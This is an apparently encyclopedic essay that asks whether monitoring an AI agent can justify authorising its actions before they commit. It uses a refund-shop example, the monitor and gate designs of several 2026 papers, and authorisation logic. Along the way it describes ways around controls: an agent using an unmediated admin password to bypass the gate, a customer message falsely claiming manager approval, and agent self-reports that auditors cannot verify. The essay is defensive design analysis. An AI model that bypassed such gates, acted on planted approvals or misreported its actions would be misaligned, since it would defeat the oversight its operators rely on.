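# Whether monitoring a system can justify authorising its actions in advance

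## What monitoring and authorisation are, and three forms of the question

Monitoring a computer system means observing it while it runs and judging whether its behaviour meets a requirement. Authorising an action means giving permission for it, and only someone entitled to give that permission can do so. The study of monitoring developed within software verification, which studies whether programs behave as they should, while authorisation belongs to computer security and concerns who may do what. Both are relevant whenever an organisation lets software act on its behalf, and AI agents (language models that choose their own steps and carry them out with software tools) have made this common. According to *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), the work of such agents in businesses already includes issuing refunds, changing cloud infrastructure, handling credentials and approving spending.

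Can a verdict reached by observing a running system justify authorising that system's actions before they take effect? An organisation that watches its agent closely may think so. Meyman claims in a 2026 technical note to have proved that no amount of observation can justify such authorisation, but engineers have for decades built systems that seem to rely on observation for this purpose. Much of the 2026 literature has not yet been peer reviewed, and several of its authors, including Fatmi of Faramesh Labs, work for firms with their own authorisation products. These are reasons to check the arguments carefully, but they don't make the arguments wrong. Some of the disagreement arises because the wording of the question covers at least three different questions, which an example helps to distinguish.

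### One refund, from proposal to log entry

An online shop uses a software agent to handle refund requests. The shop's finance manager has written a policy with three rules. No single refund may exceed $200. Total refunds in one day may not exceed $5,000. No refund may go to an account that the fraud team has flagged. The agent is a *governed system*, meaning a system whose actions are subject to a policy that someone else sets and enforces. The definitions apply whether the agent is a large language model or a thirty-line script.

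A customer writes that a $120 food mixer arrived with a cracked bowl. The agent reads the message, finds the order and proposes to pay $120 to account 4471. This payment is a *candidate action*, meaning an action that the system has fully specified and proposed but that has not yet taken effect.

*From Intent to Execution Grant*, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the security company Chengdu Havenlon, sets out conditions under which an AI system's proposal may receive the authority to be carried out. The proposal must be fully specified, with every parameter that bears on the decision fixed at one value before the check begins. "Refund the customer with the broken mixer" is a plan, and on the paper's definition no one can authorise it yet. If the amount or the account changes after the check, the result is a different candidate for authorisation and needs its own check. The paper's reason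 is that a request passes through several stages before it becomes an operation, and the versions at different stages may not match, so approval of the request doesn't carry over to the final instruction. For example, the customer asked for "my money back", the agent may have planned to refund the whole order, and the instruction sent to the payment service may include the delivery charge or name the wrong account.

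A separate component then compares the proposal with the policy. The amount is under $200, the refund would bring the shop's payouts for the day from $3,900 to $4,020, and account 4471 is not on the fraud team's list. The component is a *monitor*, meaning that it observes a governed system and issues verdicts about it. A *verdict* is the monitor's output about an action or a whole run, and it can be compliant, violating or undecided. Here the verdict is "compliant".

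A verdict can also take a third value, "undecided". *Runtime Verification* (Bollig 2026), a set of lecture notes on the theory of monitors, treats a verdict as expressing what an observer can infer from its observations so far. If φ is the requirement and K means "the observer knows that", the monitor outputs *true* if Kφ holds, *false* if K¬φ holds, and a question mark if neither does. The observer knows φ when φ holds on every possible run of the system that fits the observations. If the fraud team's list fails to load, the monitor's observations fit both a world in which account 4471 is flagged and one in which it isn't, so the correct output is the question mark, even if the account is clean.

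The effect of a verdict depends on how the shop has connected the monitor to its other systems. A *passive monitor* reports but cannot stop an action. It might read a copy of each payment instruction and alert the finance manager when a refund breaks a rule, but by then the money has gone. A *gating monitor* blocks a candidate action unless it gives a favourable verdict. It sits between the agent and the payment service, so an instruction without a favourable verdict never reaches the service.

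Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, makes the same distinction and adds a third arrangement between the two. Monitors for verification only receive events and flag them. Monitors for adaptation may let a violation happen and then act to limit the damage. In the shop, for example, a $250 refund goes out and the monitor then suspends the agent for the rest of the day. Monitors for enforcement wrap around the system as a proxy and counter incorrect behaviour before it happens, by either suppressing an action or inserting one. A body of theory covers which policies such a proxy can enforce. The same program applying the same three rules could serve in any of these positions. Whether a monitor is passive or gating depends on how it is connected to the system, so improving its judgement does not turn a passive monitor into a gating one.

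Organisations can lose sight of this when they keep records of "approvals". In *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, Wang (2026), of the company Ond Holdings, proposes that every record should state how far the approval could have held the action back. Wang distinguishes four classes. In one, the system can pause the action before any side effect. In another, labelled "observe only", the evidence arrives after the action has run or the agent has aborted. The other two are for actions where another control layer enforced the decision and actions that ran with no hard gate. An entry marked only "approved" in the shop's records could belong to any of these classes.

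If the verdict is favourable, the refund reaches its *commit point*, the moment when an action takes effect and can no longer be withheld. For the refund, this is when the payment service accepts the instruction. Until then, the shop can cancel the refund. Afterwards, it can only ask the customer to return the money, which is a new action and much less likely to succeed. Even a fast check inspects something that has already happened if it finishes a second after the commit point.

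A *per-action authorisation* is permission for one specified candidate action, given before its commit point. The permission to pay this one refund is an example. The shop may later want to show that this permission existed. An *authorisation record* is evidence, made before execution, from which a third party can check that a stated policy permitted the action. For the mixer, it would contain the exact refund, the version of the policy, the running total and the fraud list as they stood at the time, the decision, and the person or rule whose authority the decision relied on. Wu and colleagues distinguish this record from the grant, which is the authority itself and is valid for one use on one candidate. They also require current conditions to be checked again when the grant is used, since the fraud team might flag account 4471 in the minute between decision and payment.

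After the payment, the agent's software writes a line in a log: the time, $120, account 4471, paid. This line becomes part of the *trace*, the recorded sequence of the system's actions and observable states. A log line can contain almost the same data as an authorisation record, but it can't stand in for one, because it describes a payment that has already happened, whereas the authorisation record existed while the shop could still refuse. Nor can an authorisation record stand in for a log line. As Wu and colleagues point out, a record of the release conditions doesn't show that anyone used the permission or that the money arrived.

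Two more terms describe the arrangement as a whole. *Complete mediation* means that no action can take effect without passing the gate. The idea goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper on computer protection. *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, a set of lecture slides, gives their principle as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." If the refund agent also holds a password for the payment service's administration page, the shop lacks complete mediation, and studying the gate alone would not reveal this. To *fail closed* is to refuse the action when the check fails, is missing or cannot be completed. Fatmi requires this, so that execution goes ahead only on explicit permission, and a missing policy or a system failure leads to denial or delay. If the fraud list doesn't load and the gate fails closed, no refunds are paid. Customers with broken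 mixers have to wait, and the finance manager has to decide how long a delay the shop can accept.

### Evidence and permission

A worker in the shop's warehouse remembers packing the mixer, has seen the photograph of the cracked bowl and happened to read the fraud list that morning. She has better evidence than the monitor that the refund is in order, but she can't authorise it. The finance manager can authorise it, even carelessly and on worse evidence.

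Evidence that an action is acceptable bears on whether something is true, such as whether the refund is within the limits or the account is clean. It comes in degrees and anybody can have it, whereas permission depends on who gives it. If account 4471 turns out to belong to a fraudster whom nobody had flagged, the warehouse worker's evidence was misleading, but the manager's permission was still permission, and the agent that acted on it did what it was allowed to do. The manager may deserve blame for giving it. Accumulating more evidence doesn't seem to turn it into permission at any point, so ten colleagues who are all sure about the mixer are in the same position as one.

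*AIRGuard* (2026) describes a guard that builds this distinction into a rule for tool-using agents. Anything the agent reads while it works may inform its reasoning, but only the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent can authorise a side effect. If the customer's message ends with "Your manager has already approved $190 for me", that sentence is at best weak evidence that the manager gave permission. An agent that treated it as the permission itself would pay $190 to any customer who wrote it.

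*Right-to-Act* (2026) goes a step further and separates whether policy or authority permits an action from whether the decision meets the structural conditions that make it legitimate to execute at all. For example, a refund might satisfy all three of the shop's rules even though nobody had established that the customer bought a mixer. This is a fair warning about incomplete policies, but it is less clear that the distinction identifies anything beyond evidence and permission. The manager could add "the customer must have bought the item" as a fourth rule, and the ordinary question of permission would then cover it.

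A monitor's verdict may still play a part in giving permission. For example, the manager might announce that the agent may pay any refund that passes the check. The monitor would then report whether a refund passes, and the manager's announcement would entitle the agent to pay it if it does. Whether the verdict and the announcement together amount to an authorisation is one of the points in dispute.

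### Permission for one action and permission for many

The manager could approve each refund herself, or she could say on the first of the month that the agent may issue refunds of up to $50 without asking until the thirty-first. This second option is a *standing permission*, which is permission given in advance for a class of actions or a period of operation. She gives it without having seen any of the refunds it covers.

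Ordinary access control is mostly of this kind. Identity systems determine who may use the refund tool but, as Fatmi observes, not whether a particular refund should go through. Consumer AI products offer both kinds. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes settings that let a user always allow an action, require approval for it or block it, so that an agent may read a calendar at any time but must ask before it sends an invitation. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode in which the user approves a whole plan before work starts. This falls between the two kinds, because the user has seen the intended steps but not the exact commands.

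In practice, people tend to move towards standing permission. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on a study by Anthropic, reports that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and that users grant more freedom as they gain experience. By June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these users had a rule broad enough to let practically anything through.

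Under the change Anthropic announced in that post, new sessions on its individual and team plans send tool calls through a classifier by default from August 2026. The classifier is a gating monitor because it can block a call before it runs. A user who leaves this auto mode on gives a standing permission that relies on the classifier. Auto mode also suspends the very broad rules just mentioned because they would let commands skip the classifier, which is a concern about complete mediation. Narrower rules still apply before the classifier.

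### Three questions in the same words

The question "Can monitoring justify authorising the refund agent's actions in advance?" might mean any of the following. Here, something "licenses" an action if it is enough to justify permitting it.

- **Past runs.** Can verdicts on what the agent has already done license a new action? The manager has a trace of 10,000 refunds, all compliant, and a new proposal that nobody has checked.
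- **The held action.** Can a verdict on a candidate action, reached while the gate holds that action back, license it? The manager has a "compliant" for the $120 refund to account 4471, and the money has not moved.
- **Standing permission.** Can the presence of a monitor license a permission given in advance for a class of actions or a period? The manager wants to let the agent run until the end of December because the monitor will be there.

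In the first form of the question we judge a history, in the second a single proposal, and in the third an arrangement of people and machinery. The answers can therefore differ, and it is easy to construct cases in the shop where they do.

Suppose the fraud team flags account 4471 an hour before the agent with 10,000 compliant refunds proposes to pay it. Every past verdict was correct, but a permission based on those verdicts alone would send $120 to a flagged account. A check on the held refund would find the flag and return "violating". An agent on its first morning has no past runs to support a payment, but if it proposes a refund that meets all three rules, the check on the held refund gives the same favourable result as it would for an agent with a long record.

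Reliable checks on held actions can also fail to justify standing permission. Suppose the gate has never returned a wrong verdict, but the agent also has that password for the payment service's administration page. Each verdict might be a good reason to let the refund it covers go through. The manager would still be unwise to rely on the gate and give the agent standing permission for all of December, because the agent could use the password to issue refunds that never reach the gate.

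Monitoring can also help to justify a standing permission without justifying any single payment. Suppose the shop has only a passive monitor, which alerts the manager within a minute of a bad refund, and the payment service itself refuses to pay out more than $5,000 a day. The alerts come too late to justify any individual refund, and sooner or later a flagged account will get its money. But the manager knows roughly what the worst day would cost, and she can switch the agent off after the first alert. She might reasonably accept that risk and leave the agent running.

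## The argument that observation cannot produce an authorisation

Meyman makes the most general case against monitoring as a source of permission. His technical note concerns the evidence of permission that a regulator may demand before an AI system acts. He works for FERZ, Inc., which publishes standards for AI authorisation, and he posted the note on Zenodo, where researchers deposit their own papers. According to FERZ's *Curation policy*, the company maintains a collection of such papers there and reviews them for scope, clear method and consistent use of FERZ's published definitions.

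The note calls the requirement *ex-ante authorisation* ("ex ante" means beforehand). Under a regime that imposes it, each consequential action needs authorisation before execution, through a reproducible and independently verifiable decision over the policy, the context and the exact action proposed. Write P for the policy, C for the context and a for the candidate action. There must then be a decision

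D(P, C, a) ∈ {permit, refuse}

that exists before a reaches its commit point, that comes out the same whenever anyone repeats it with the same inputs, and that an outsider can check. For the cracked mixer, P is the shop's three refund rules, C includes the $3,900 already paid out that day and the fraud list as it stood, and a is the payment of $120 to account 4471. Meyman's word for the evidence that such a decision leaves behind is an "artifact", and it corresponds closely to an authorisation record.

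The proof has three lemmas. The note's abstract states each in a sentence, and the steps below are reconstructed from those sentences.

1. Timing: observability signals come causally after the governed system has generated the candidate action.
2. Verification: nobody can verify an artifact drawn from observing and characterising the system independently of that system.
3. Composition: no combination of observational outputs escapes these constraints.

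Meyman draws two corollaries, latency independence and intervention independence. Presumably they mean that neither a faster monitor nor one with the power to step in does any better. He concludes that monitoring, guardrails (filters around a model) and human-in-the-loop approval may describe, filter or interrupt what a system does, but never produce the artifact.

### Between the proposal and the payment

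The timing lemma is true. A monitor can't observe a proposal that the agent has yet to make. But the requirement concerns a different moment. Suppose the agent generates the refund at time t_g, the monitor's signal arrives at t_s, the decision falls at t_d, and the payment service accepts the instruction at t_e. The lemma says that t_g < t_s. The requirement says that t_d < t_e. Both can hold at once:

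t_g < t_s ≤ t_d < t_e

If the agent proposes the refund at noon, the check returns its result a fifth of a second later, and the payment service receives the instruction only after that, then the check's signal comes after generation but before payment. To get from the lemma to the theorem, Meyman would need the further premise that anything after generation comes too late to authorise, which would disqualify nearly every authoriser, including his own.

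In a separate paper, Meyman defines execution-time authorisation as a deterministic layer that evaluates "canonicalized action instances" against a versioned policy and the state of the governed system before execution. (Canonicalising a proposal means rewriting it in one standard form, so that two ways of writing the same refund come out identical.) An action instance has to exist before anything can evaluate it. Fatmi puts his authorisation boundary between t_g and t_e, after the agent's reasoning can no longer influence the proposal and before any contact with outside systems. The algorithm in *Before the Tool Call* (2026) works in the same interval. It takes a tool call, which is the instruction an agent uses to operate a piece of software, and returns a signed decision to allow or deny that call.

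An authorisation could in principle come before the proposal. The finance manager might read the customer's complaint and sign a permission to pay exactly $120 to account 4471. But some component still has to compare the agent's proposed refund with what she signed, and it can't do that until the agent has generated the proposal.

A more charitable reading takes "causally posterior" to mean that the agent caused the signal, so a broken or devious agent may have distorted it. This is a reasonable worry about a log that the agent writes. It is a weaker objection to a check on the candidate action, because every authoriser has to judge proposals that the agent has shaped, and the purpose of the check is to catch bad ones. The worry becomes serious again if the agent also supplies the facts used to check its proposal, such as whether the customer ever bought a mixer. But it is then the worry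 behind the verification lemma, and has nothing to do with timing.

### What an outsider can check without the agent

Suppose the agent's log reads "purchase confirmed, fraud list consulted, refund within policy". An auditor has no evidence for this entry except the agent's own report. Having a second model read the agent's reasoning and report that the agent intended an ordinary refund raises the same problem, because nothing outside the agent determines what it intended. Running the agent again may not help, since its reasoning is probabilistic and the second run could produce a different account. The lemma seems right for self-reports and inferred states like these.

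The argument seems wrong for a check that compares a recorded action with a recorded policy. Each decision record in Fatmi's design has seven fields: a sequence number, a hash of the canonical action, the policy version, a hash of the relevant system state, the outcome, the time, and a hash of the previous record. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data. Anyone with the same data gets the same fingerprint, and finding different data with that fingerprint is practically impossible.

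An auditor could check the mixer refund without the agent, which the shop may have switched off a year earlier. She obtains the payment instruction, calculates its hash and compares it with the record. She does the same with the archived state, which contains the day's running total and the fraud list. She then runs the named version of the policy on the instruction and the state, and checks whether the result matches the recorded "permit". Finally, she recalculates the chain of hashes to see whether anyone has removed or altered an entry.

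Meyman might reply that a payment instruction is the action itself, whereas his lemma concerns artifacts "derived from observational characterization". This would defend the lemma, but only by excluding any monitor that reads the instruction and applies the policy to it.

The auditor still needs data beyond the record, although Fatmi claims that replay does not. The record holds only a hash of the state, and nobody can recover a fraud list from its hash, so the shop has to keep the list. The source of the state also matters. If the day's total came from the agent's own tally and the true figure was $4,950 instead of $3,900, the auditor will exactly reproduce a wrong decision. If the total came from the payment service's ledger, the agent played no part in producing it. Meyman's own authoriser also takes the governed system's state as an input, so he too has to explain where that state comes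 from.

The meaning of the policy must also stay fixed. FERZ's *The Enterprise AI Governance Buyer's Guide* warns of "definition laundering", in which changing a definition later alters whether past decisions count as compliant. The shop's $5,000 limit, for example, depends on when a day begins. If the shop moves the start of its day from midnight to 6 a.m., a refund made at 2 a.m. counts towards a different day's total, even though the wording of the rule is the same. The guide therefore requires a cryptographic link between each decision and the definitions in force at the time.

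In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026), who works at Mashin, Inc., gives a related reason to distrust what monitors record. The log of a monitored system comes from a different system than the one it describes, so the two can diverge. The logging system may miss events, rely on an incomplete model of the system it watches, or keep the same model after that system changes. McCann proposes a single boundary that both decides on each effect and performs it, so that the record of governance is also the record of execution. He says that such a record cannot diverge from what happened. This is probably too strong for effects that depend on external systems, since a payment service can accept an instruction and then fail to move the money. Fatmi also wants a mandatory boundary, but writes that its records prove only which decision it reached and in what order, not whether downstream systems complied.

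### When a policy joins the observations

However the outputs of several monitors are combined, the result can't exist before the latest of them, so the timing constraint still applies. Whether the combination helps with verification depends on whether the monitors are independent of the agent. If the agent reports a running total of $3,900 and the payment service's ledger also shows $3,900, the auditor can verify the ledger without the agent, and the match gives her some reason to trust the agent's figure. The lemma would hold for a shop where five monitors all read a log that the agent writes, because the fifth monitor is no more independent of the agent than the first.

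The other inputs f may take matter even more. A check on a refund uses a policy P as well as observations o, so its form is f(o, P). The policy is not an observation. The finance manager wrote it before the agent proposed anything, and it specifies what is allowed, whereas a log records what happened.

The three lemmas don't establish a theorem that rules out monitors but not authorisers, whether or not applying a policy counts as composing observations. If it does count, the composition lemma covers Meyman's own authoriser, which combines an action, a state and a policy, and the theorem implies that his authoriser can't authorise anything. If it doesn't, the lemma doesn't cover a monitor that compares a held action with a policy. Runtime verification monitors routinely do at least the comparison, since in Bollig's definition a verdict already concerns a requirement φ.

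They do rule out observation with no norm attached. A shop can have accurate logs of its past refunds and still have no rule about the next one. Some vendors sell little more than this as governance. Meyman describes dashboards, drift detection and cryptographic signing that help an organisation prepare for an audit but let actions through when the governance conditions fail. His paper, which introduces a six-criterion, yes-or-no test called the Enforcement Test Protocol, names five differences between such tools and systems that prevent unauthorised actions: where enforcement takes place, what a signature means, how the system behaves on failure, how well it resists bypass, and who controls overrides. None of the five concerns whether the component observes the governed system, so a gating monitor that refuses by default and signs its verdicts before the commit point could do well on all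 of them.

In *The Authorization Boundary*, Meyman (2026) defines authorisation in a way that comes even closer to the monitoring he wants to exclude. He distinguishes access authorisation, which verifies identity and scope, from action authorisation, which he describes as evidence that a specific output complies with the policy version governing it at the time. A monitor supplies evidence of compliance when it returns "compliant". Meyman adds conditions about determinism, timing and independent checking. Many monitors fail these conditions, but a monitor's designer can set out to meet them.

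### Faster monitors and monitors that can step in

The latency corollary rests on the timing lemma and has the same weakness. Even a monitor with no delay would signal after generation, so on Meyman's reasoning speed can't help. But if a gate holds the refund until the check is done, a slow check delays the payment, and the verdict still comes before it. Meyman is right that a faster alert is still only an alert, but that is because the system acts without waiting for it.

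The intervention corollary is more convincing. Suppose the shop's monitor can cancel a refund that breaks a rule and otherwise does nothing. If the mixer refund goes through, the monitor may have checked it and found no fault, crashed, or never received the instruction. An auditor would have no proof that the policy permitted the payment. The power to stop actions is therefore not a power to authorise them, and Meyman is right to separate the two. But the shop could close this gap without replacing the monitor. It could require an explicit "compliant" verdict before any payment, and have the monitor sign the verdict and store it with the refund, the policy version and the facts it relied on. If the check is deterministic, the result meets every condition on D.

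His claim about human approval is harder to accept. Schrock (2026), of the company EMILIA Protocol, specifies a receipt for such approval in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*. Before execution, a key held by the approver signs a statement containing a hash of the exact action, a reference to the policy, a single-use number, the intended audience and a validity period. Another party can later verify the recorded event offline. In the shop, an auditor could establish that the holder of the finance manager's key had approved this refund, under this policy, before the money moved.

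She could not rerun the manager and get the same answer. If an authorisation must be reproducible in that sense, no human judgement can count as ex-ante authorisation, which is odd when the authority to make refunds comes from the manager. Fatmi's design suggests a way round this. His boundary can defer an action, wait for a person's approval, add the approval to the state and evaluate the action again. The manager's decision then becomes a recorded input, and anyone can reproduce the outcome of the rule "permit if the manager has approved".

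In an earlier version of the draft, *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), which the Internet Engineering Task Force hosts as a working document, Schrock writes that "A receipt is evidence, not authorization" and leaves the decision to an authorisation server. As evidence, the receipt may still be what an auditor needs.

### Faramesh's case against logs

Fatmi reaches a conclusion like Meyman's through a more concrete argument. On his account, an observability system maps effects to logs, E ↦ L, so it starts from things that have already happened. It can't show what a different policy would have allowed, re-evaluate old decisions when the policy changes, or block paths that bypass the controls. If it fails, the actions it monitors can still go ahead.

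His best example is a single line in an execution log showing that a refund went through. The policy may have explicitly permitted the refund, there may have been no policy on it, a person may have approved it after the system escalated it, or enforcement may have failed. The line looks the same in all four cases, so anyone who tries to infer from it how the refund was authorised, or whether it was, is guessing, and more lines like it wouldn't reduce the guesswork.

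The argument from counterfactuals and policy changes depends on how much the log contains. Suppose the finance manager lowers the limit for a single refund from $200 to $100 and wants to know which of last month's refunds the new rule would have stopped. She can find out from a payment log that includes amounts. The rule about flagged accounts is harder to replay, because she needs the fraud list as it stood at the moment of each payment. And no log of payments can show what a looser rule would have let through, since it has no entries for refunds that the gate refused. Replaying decisions therefore requires a record of all proposals, including the refused ones, together with the policy version and the facts behind each decision. Fatmi's boundary saves this information, but a monitor with access to the proposals could save it too.

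One of Fatmi's case studies weakens his argument. An agent may make identical tool calls whether it is sending a routine notification or an email in a bulk marketing campaign. He argues that a system that sees only tool calls can't tell the two apart, and that his canonical form is needed. But his rules for the canonical form discard the agent's reasoning and the prompt, and they require any two proposals with equivalent effects to receive the same form. His boundary must therefore treat the two emails as the same action unless their effects differ, for example in the number of recipients, and a monitor can detect that difference too.

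Bypass and failure are real weaknesses of passive monitors, but badly connected gates share them. *Before the Tool Call* concedes that its authoriser works only if the surrounding software calls it, so the paper presents non-bypassability as a proposition that depends on trusting the platform. Fatmi likewise assumes that the systems that execute actions follow the boundary's decisions.

McCann calculates that if a monitor covers 99 percent of the paths by which a system can produce effects, and the system takes n independent actions, the chance that at least one escapes observation is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63 percent after 100 actions and 99.996 percent after 1,000. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies equally to a gate that covers 99 percent of the paths. It also assumes that each action has a one percent chance of taking an uncovered path, whereas an agent that has found the payment service's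 administration page may use it for every refund, and one that has no reason to look for it may never use it.

### What counts as a monitor

McCann grants that a monitor could prevent violations if it had the authority and the mechanism to block them, "at which point it is no longer a monitor". He would call it a governance boundary. Anyone may define words in this way, but once McCann has done so, the statement that monitors can't prevent violations tells us nothing about machinery. It is true for the same reason that no bachelor is married. (His separate argument from Rice's theorem, about what programs can decide about other programs, does make a substantive claim.)

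Cassar, by contrast, uses "monitor" both for components that flag violations and for components that suppress them. The table compares four ways of connecting one program that applies the shop's three rules, to show how much depends on the choice of word. The second row corresponds to what Fatmi calls shadow mode, in which his boundary evaluates and records each decision without enforcing it.

| How the shop connects the program | Can it stop the refund? | Is there a checkable record from before the payment? |
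|---|---|---|
| It reads a copy of the instruction after payment | No | No |
| It evaluates the proposal and saves a full record, but the payment doesn't wait | No | Yes |
| It holds the refund and blocks violations, but saves nothing | Yes | No |
| It holds the refund until it has issued and saved a permit | Yes | Yes |

Under McCann's definition, the program is a monitor in the first two rows and a boundary in the last two. Meyman appears to count the first three as observability and to reserve "authorisation" for the fourth. For Cassar, it could be a monitor in all four. They could all agree about what the program does in each row and still disagree about whether "a monitor" can authorise a refund. The table also shows that stopping an action is separate from documenting whether it was permitted. In shadow mode, the shop might have a careful record of a "deny" decision for a refund that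 went out anyway.

Meyman's Authorization Artifact Test applies the distinction to purchasing. The FERZ guide uses it to help companies evaluate vendors, along with a trial in which a third party must replay a past decision offline from exported evidence. The guide also requires the product to issue an explicit verdict before execution. These are sensible requirements, but the checklist also has an entry for rejecting products of the "observability class", and it isn't clear what this adds. A product that passes the replay and issues its verdicts in time gives the buyer what she wanted, and she can reject one that fails without settling which class it belongs to.

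### Whether the law asks for a record of each action

Meyman's theorem applies only where a regulatory regime imposes an ex-ante requirement, so a company must know whether it is subject to one before it can tell whether the theorem affects it. According to the FERZ guide, the requirement appears in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, Article 22 of the GDPR (the EU's data protection regulation), provisions of American health-data and defence-procurement rules, and the "Govern" function of the AI risk management framework published by NIST, the American standards institute. The NIST framework is voluntary, so it imposes nothing on organisations that haven't adopted it. The guide's reading of the two European articles is a legal interpretation by a company with an interest in the answer.

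Others who favour the interpretation treat it as something they still have to argue for. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, contends that organisations should have to show evidence of oversight for each action an agent takes, not just for each model. According to the post, most discussions of Article 14 treat human oversight as a property of a deployment, which a company establishes when it validates the model, installs a dashboard and writes a playbook. The post objects that agents act at runtime, one tool call at a time, and can cause harm through a sequence of steps that each look innocent. This is a good reason to want oversight of single actions, but it doesn't show that Article 14 already requires a replayable record of each one.

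Meyman's own survey of regulation supports the same conclusion. He compares frameworks in the EU, the United States and the Asia-Pacific region, and finds that recent consultations do not adequately specify what has to happen when an AI system's intention becomes a real effect. He derives his requirements from the engineering of autonomous systems and from a "regulatory trajectory toward decision-level proof". That trajectory is a forecast, and it may be right. But a law can demand a result without specifying the mechanism, and a company might then comply by using any mechanism that achieves the result, including a gating monitor.

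The mapping of Article 14 also fits awkwardly with the theorem. According to the forum post, the article requires human oversight to be effective while a system is in use. But Meyman's note lists human approval among the things that can't produce the required artifact. If both the note and the mapping were correct, a finance manager who examined and approved every refund would still not satisfy Article 14, even though the article is about human oversight. Any defence of that result would have to come from the wording of Article 14. The claim about Article 22 likewise needs support from that article's text, which the theorem can't supply because it assumes the requirement.

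## How a verdict can serve as a premise in an authorisation

A check on the mixer refund combines a policy with observations from a different source. Authorisation logic, a branch of computer security, treats a permission as the conclusion of a proof and tracks who contributed each premise. We can use it to ask precisely what a monitor's verdict adds to a permission.

### Statements, trust and delegation

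The basic notation comes from *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993). A *principal* is anything that can be the source of a statement, such as a person, a machine or a cryptographic key. "A says s" means that the statement s, which can be a fact or a command, comes from principal A. In this technical sense, a monitor "says" that account 4471 is clean when it sends a message to that effect which others can trace to its key.

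Nothing about s follows from "A says s" alone. Whoever receives the statement also has to trust A on that point, and the calculus defines this trust as

A controls s = (A says s) → s

An access control list, which specifies who can make which requests of a server, then becomes a list of "controls" statements. A customer's claim that the manager has already approved $190 has the form "Customer says (Manager says pay $190)". The shop can conclude "Manager says pay $190" from this claim only if it trusts customers about what its manager has said.

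Appel and Felten (1999), in *Proof-Carrying Authentication*, turned this kind of reasoning into a procedure. The party requesting access constructs a proof that it is authorised, and the server only checks the proof. They chose a logic so expressive that no algorithm can find a proof of every true statement, but checking a finished proof is still simple. In their example, a client justifies reading one file with a proof of 123 words. Bauer, Schneider and Felten (2002), in *A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web*, built a working system on the same idea.

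In the shop, the refund agent could assemble the proof for its own refund. The gate would not have to trust the agent, because a correct checker would reject any invalid proof.

### A proof for the mixer refund

Let r be the refund of $120 to account 4471, and let pay(r) mean that r may go ahead. To keep the proof short, suppose the manager's policy requires only that the refund is within the $200 limit and that the account is clean. The gate starts with five premises.

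1. Manager controls pay(r). The shop has set up the gate to obey her on refunds.
2. Manager says (within(r) and clean(4471) → pay(r)). This is her rule, applied to r.
3. Manager says (Monitor controls clean(4471)). She trusts the monitor on this point.
4. Monitor says clean(4471). This is the verdict.
5. within(r). The gate can confirm for itself that 120 is less than 200.

In Appel and Felten's logic, every principal says whatever is true and whatever follows from the other things it says. The first of these two rules is a convention that commits the manager to accepting established facts, even though she may never have heard of this refund. The proof then takes five more steps.

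6. Manager says (Monitor says clean(4471)), from 4 by the first rule.
7. Manager says clean(4471), from 3 and 6 by the second rule.
8. Manager says within(r), from 5 by the first rule.
9. Manager says pay(r), from 2, 7 and 8 by the second rule.
10. pay(r), from 1 and 9 by the definition of "controls".

Step 7 establishes only that the manager is committed to treating the account as clean. The gate never derives that the account is clean, so all ten lines would still hold if the verdict turned out to be wrong.

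However, the first rule can make the manager contradict herself. Suppose the gate also accepts, from a newer copy of the fraud list, that account 4471 is not clean. The manager then says this too under the first rule, but by step 7 she also says that the account is clean. Everything follows from a contradiction, so she now "says" that any refund may go ahead, and the gate will pay every refund she has the authority to approve. A shop that used this logic would have to look for conflicting evidence before it accepted a proof.

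### Taking away the rule or the verdict

Suppose the manager never wrote her rule, so that premise 2 is missing. We can show that no proof of pay(r) exists by describing a situation in which the other premises hold and pay(r) is false. In this situation, every principal says exactly what is true, the refund is within the limit, the account is clean, and the refund is not permitted. Premises 3, 4 and 5 hold, and so does premise 1, because it now amounts to "if pay(r), then pay(r)". The verdict is correct and the gate trusts the manager, yet nothing permits the payment. Adding more correct verdicts about clean accounts wouldn't help, however many there were, because they would also be true in this situation.

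The rule is also not enough without the verdict. Suppose the situation is the same, except that account 4471 is not clean. The rule still holds, because it covers only clean accounts. The manager's trust in the monitor also holds, since the monitor hasn't called the account clean. But pay(r) is again false. The rule doesn't authorise this refund until something establishes that the account is clean.

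The third ingredient, her trust in the monitor, is just as necessary. If she never expressed it, the monitor might be broken and mark every account clean, so its verdict on 4471 would not justify the gate treating her condition as met.

Each of these small models settles only one case. Garg and Pfenning, in *Non-Interference in Constructive Authorization Logic*, prove general results of this type, which let an administrator show that under a given policy some principals' assertions cannot affect the truth of others'. *First-Order Logic for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2020) extends such a guarantee to a logic with all the connectives of first-order logic, with computer-checked proofs. The shop might use a result like this to confirm that no output of its monitor could raise the $200 limit.

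The derivation supports the moderate position that a verdict can be a necessary premise of an authorisation without being an authorisation itself. Meyman is right that observation alone authorises nothing, because the authority has to come from a principal. But the rule didn't authorise this refund without the facts that observation supplied.

### When the proof is valid and the permission is poor

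Suppose the manager no longer wants to use fraud lists and declares instead that the monitor controls pay(x) for every refund x. The monitor is a classifier that approves nearly everything, and each refund it approves now has a short, valid proof. One might object that authorisation means little if such a proof is enough to establish it.

The refunds in this example are still authorised, because the manager had the power to permit them, even though she used it badly. The payment service must be able to check whether it has permission without assessing whether she was wise to give it, which would be impossible if every careless delegation were void. The proof also helps to assign blame, because it contains the statement in which she handed over control.

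This reply defends the logic, but it doesn't show that the manager's permission was justified. To justify it, she would need to know how often the monitor is wrong and what its mistakes cost, and the proof contains neither figure. A valid proof therefore shows that the shop permitted a refund, but the shop was right to permit it only if the delegation was well founded.

The logic does let the manager limit what she delegates. Premise 3 gave the monitor control over only one kind of fact, so a faulty monitor could misreport an account but couldn't approve a $900 refund. Howell and Kotz's *An Access-Control Calculus for Spanning Administrative Domains* extends the original calculus to support such restricted delegations. The manager could also require a joint signature, which Abadi and colleagues write as A ∧ B. If only "Monitor ∧ FraudTeam" controls clean(4471), neither can establish the fact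 alone.

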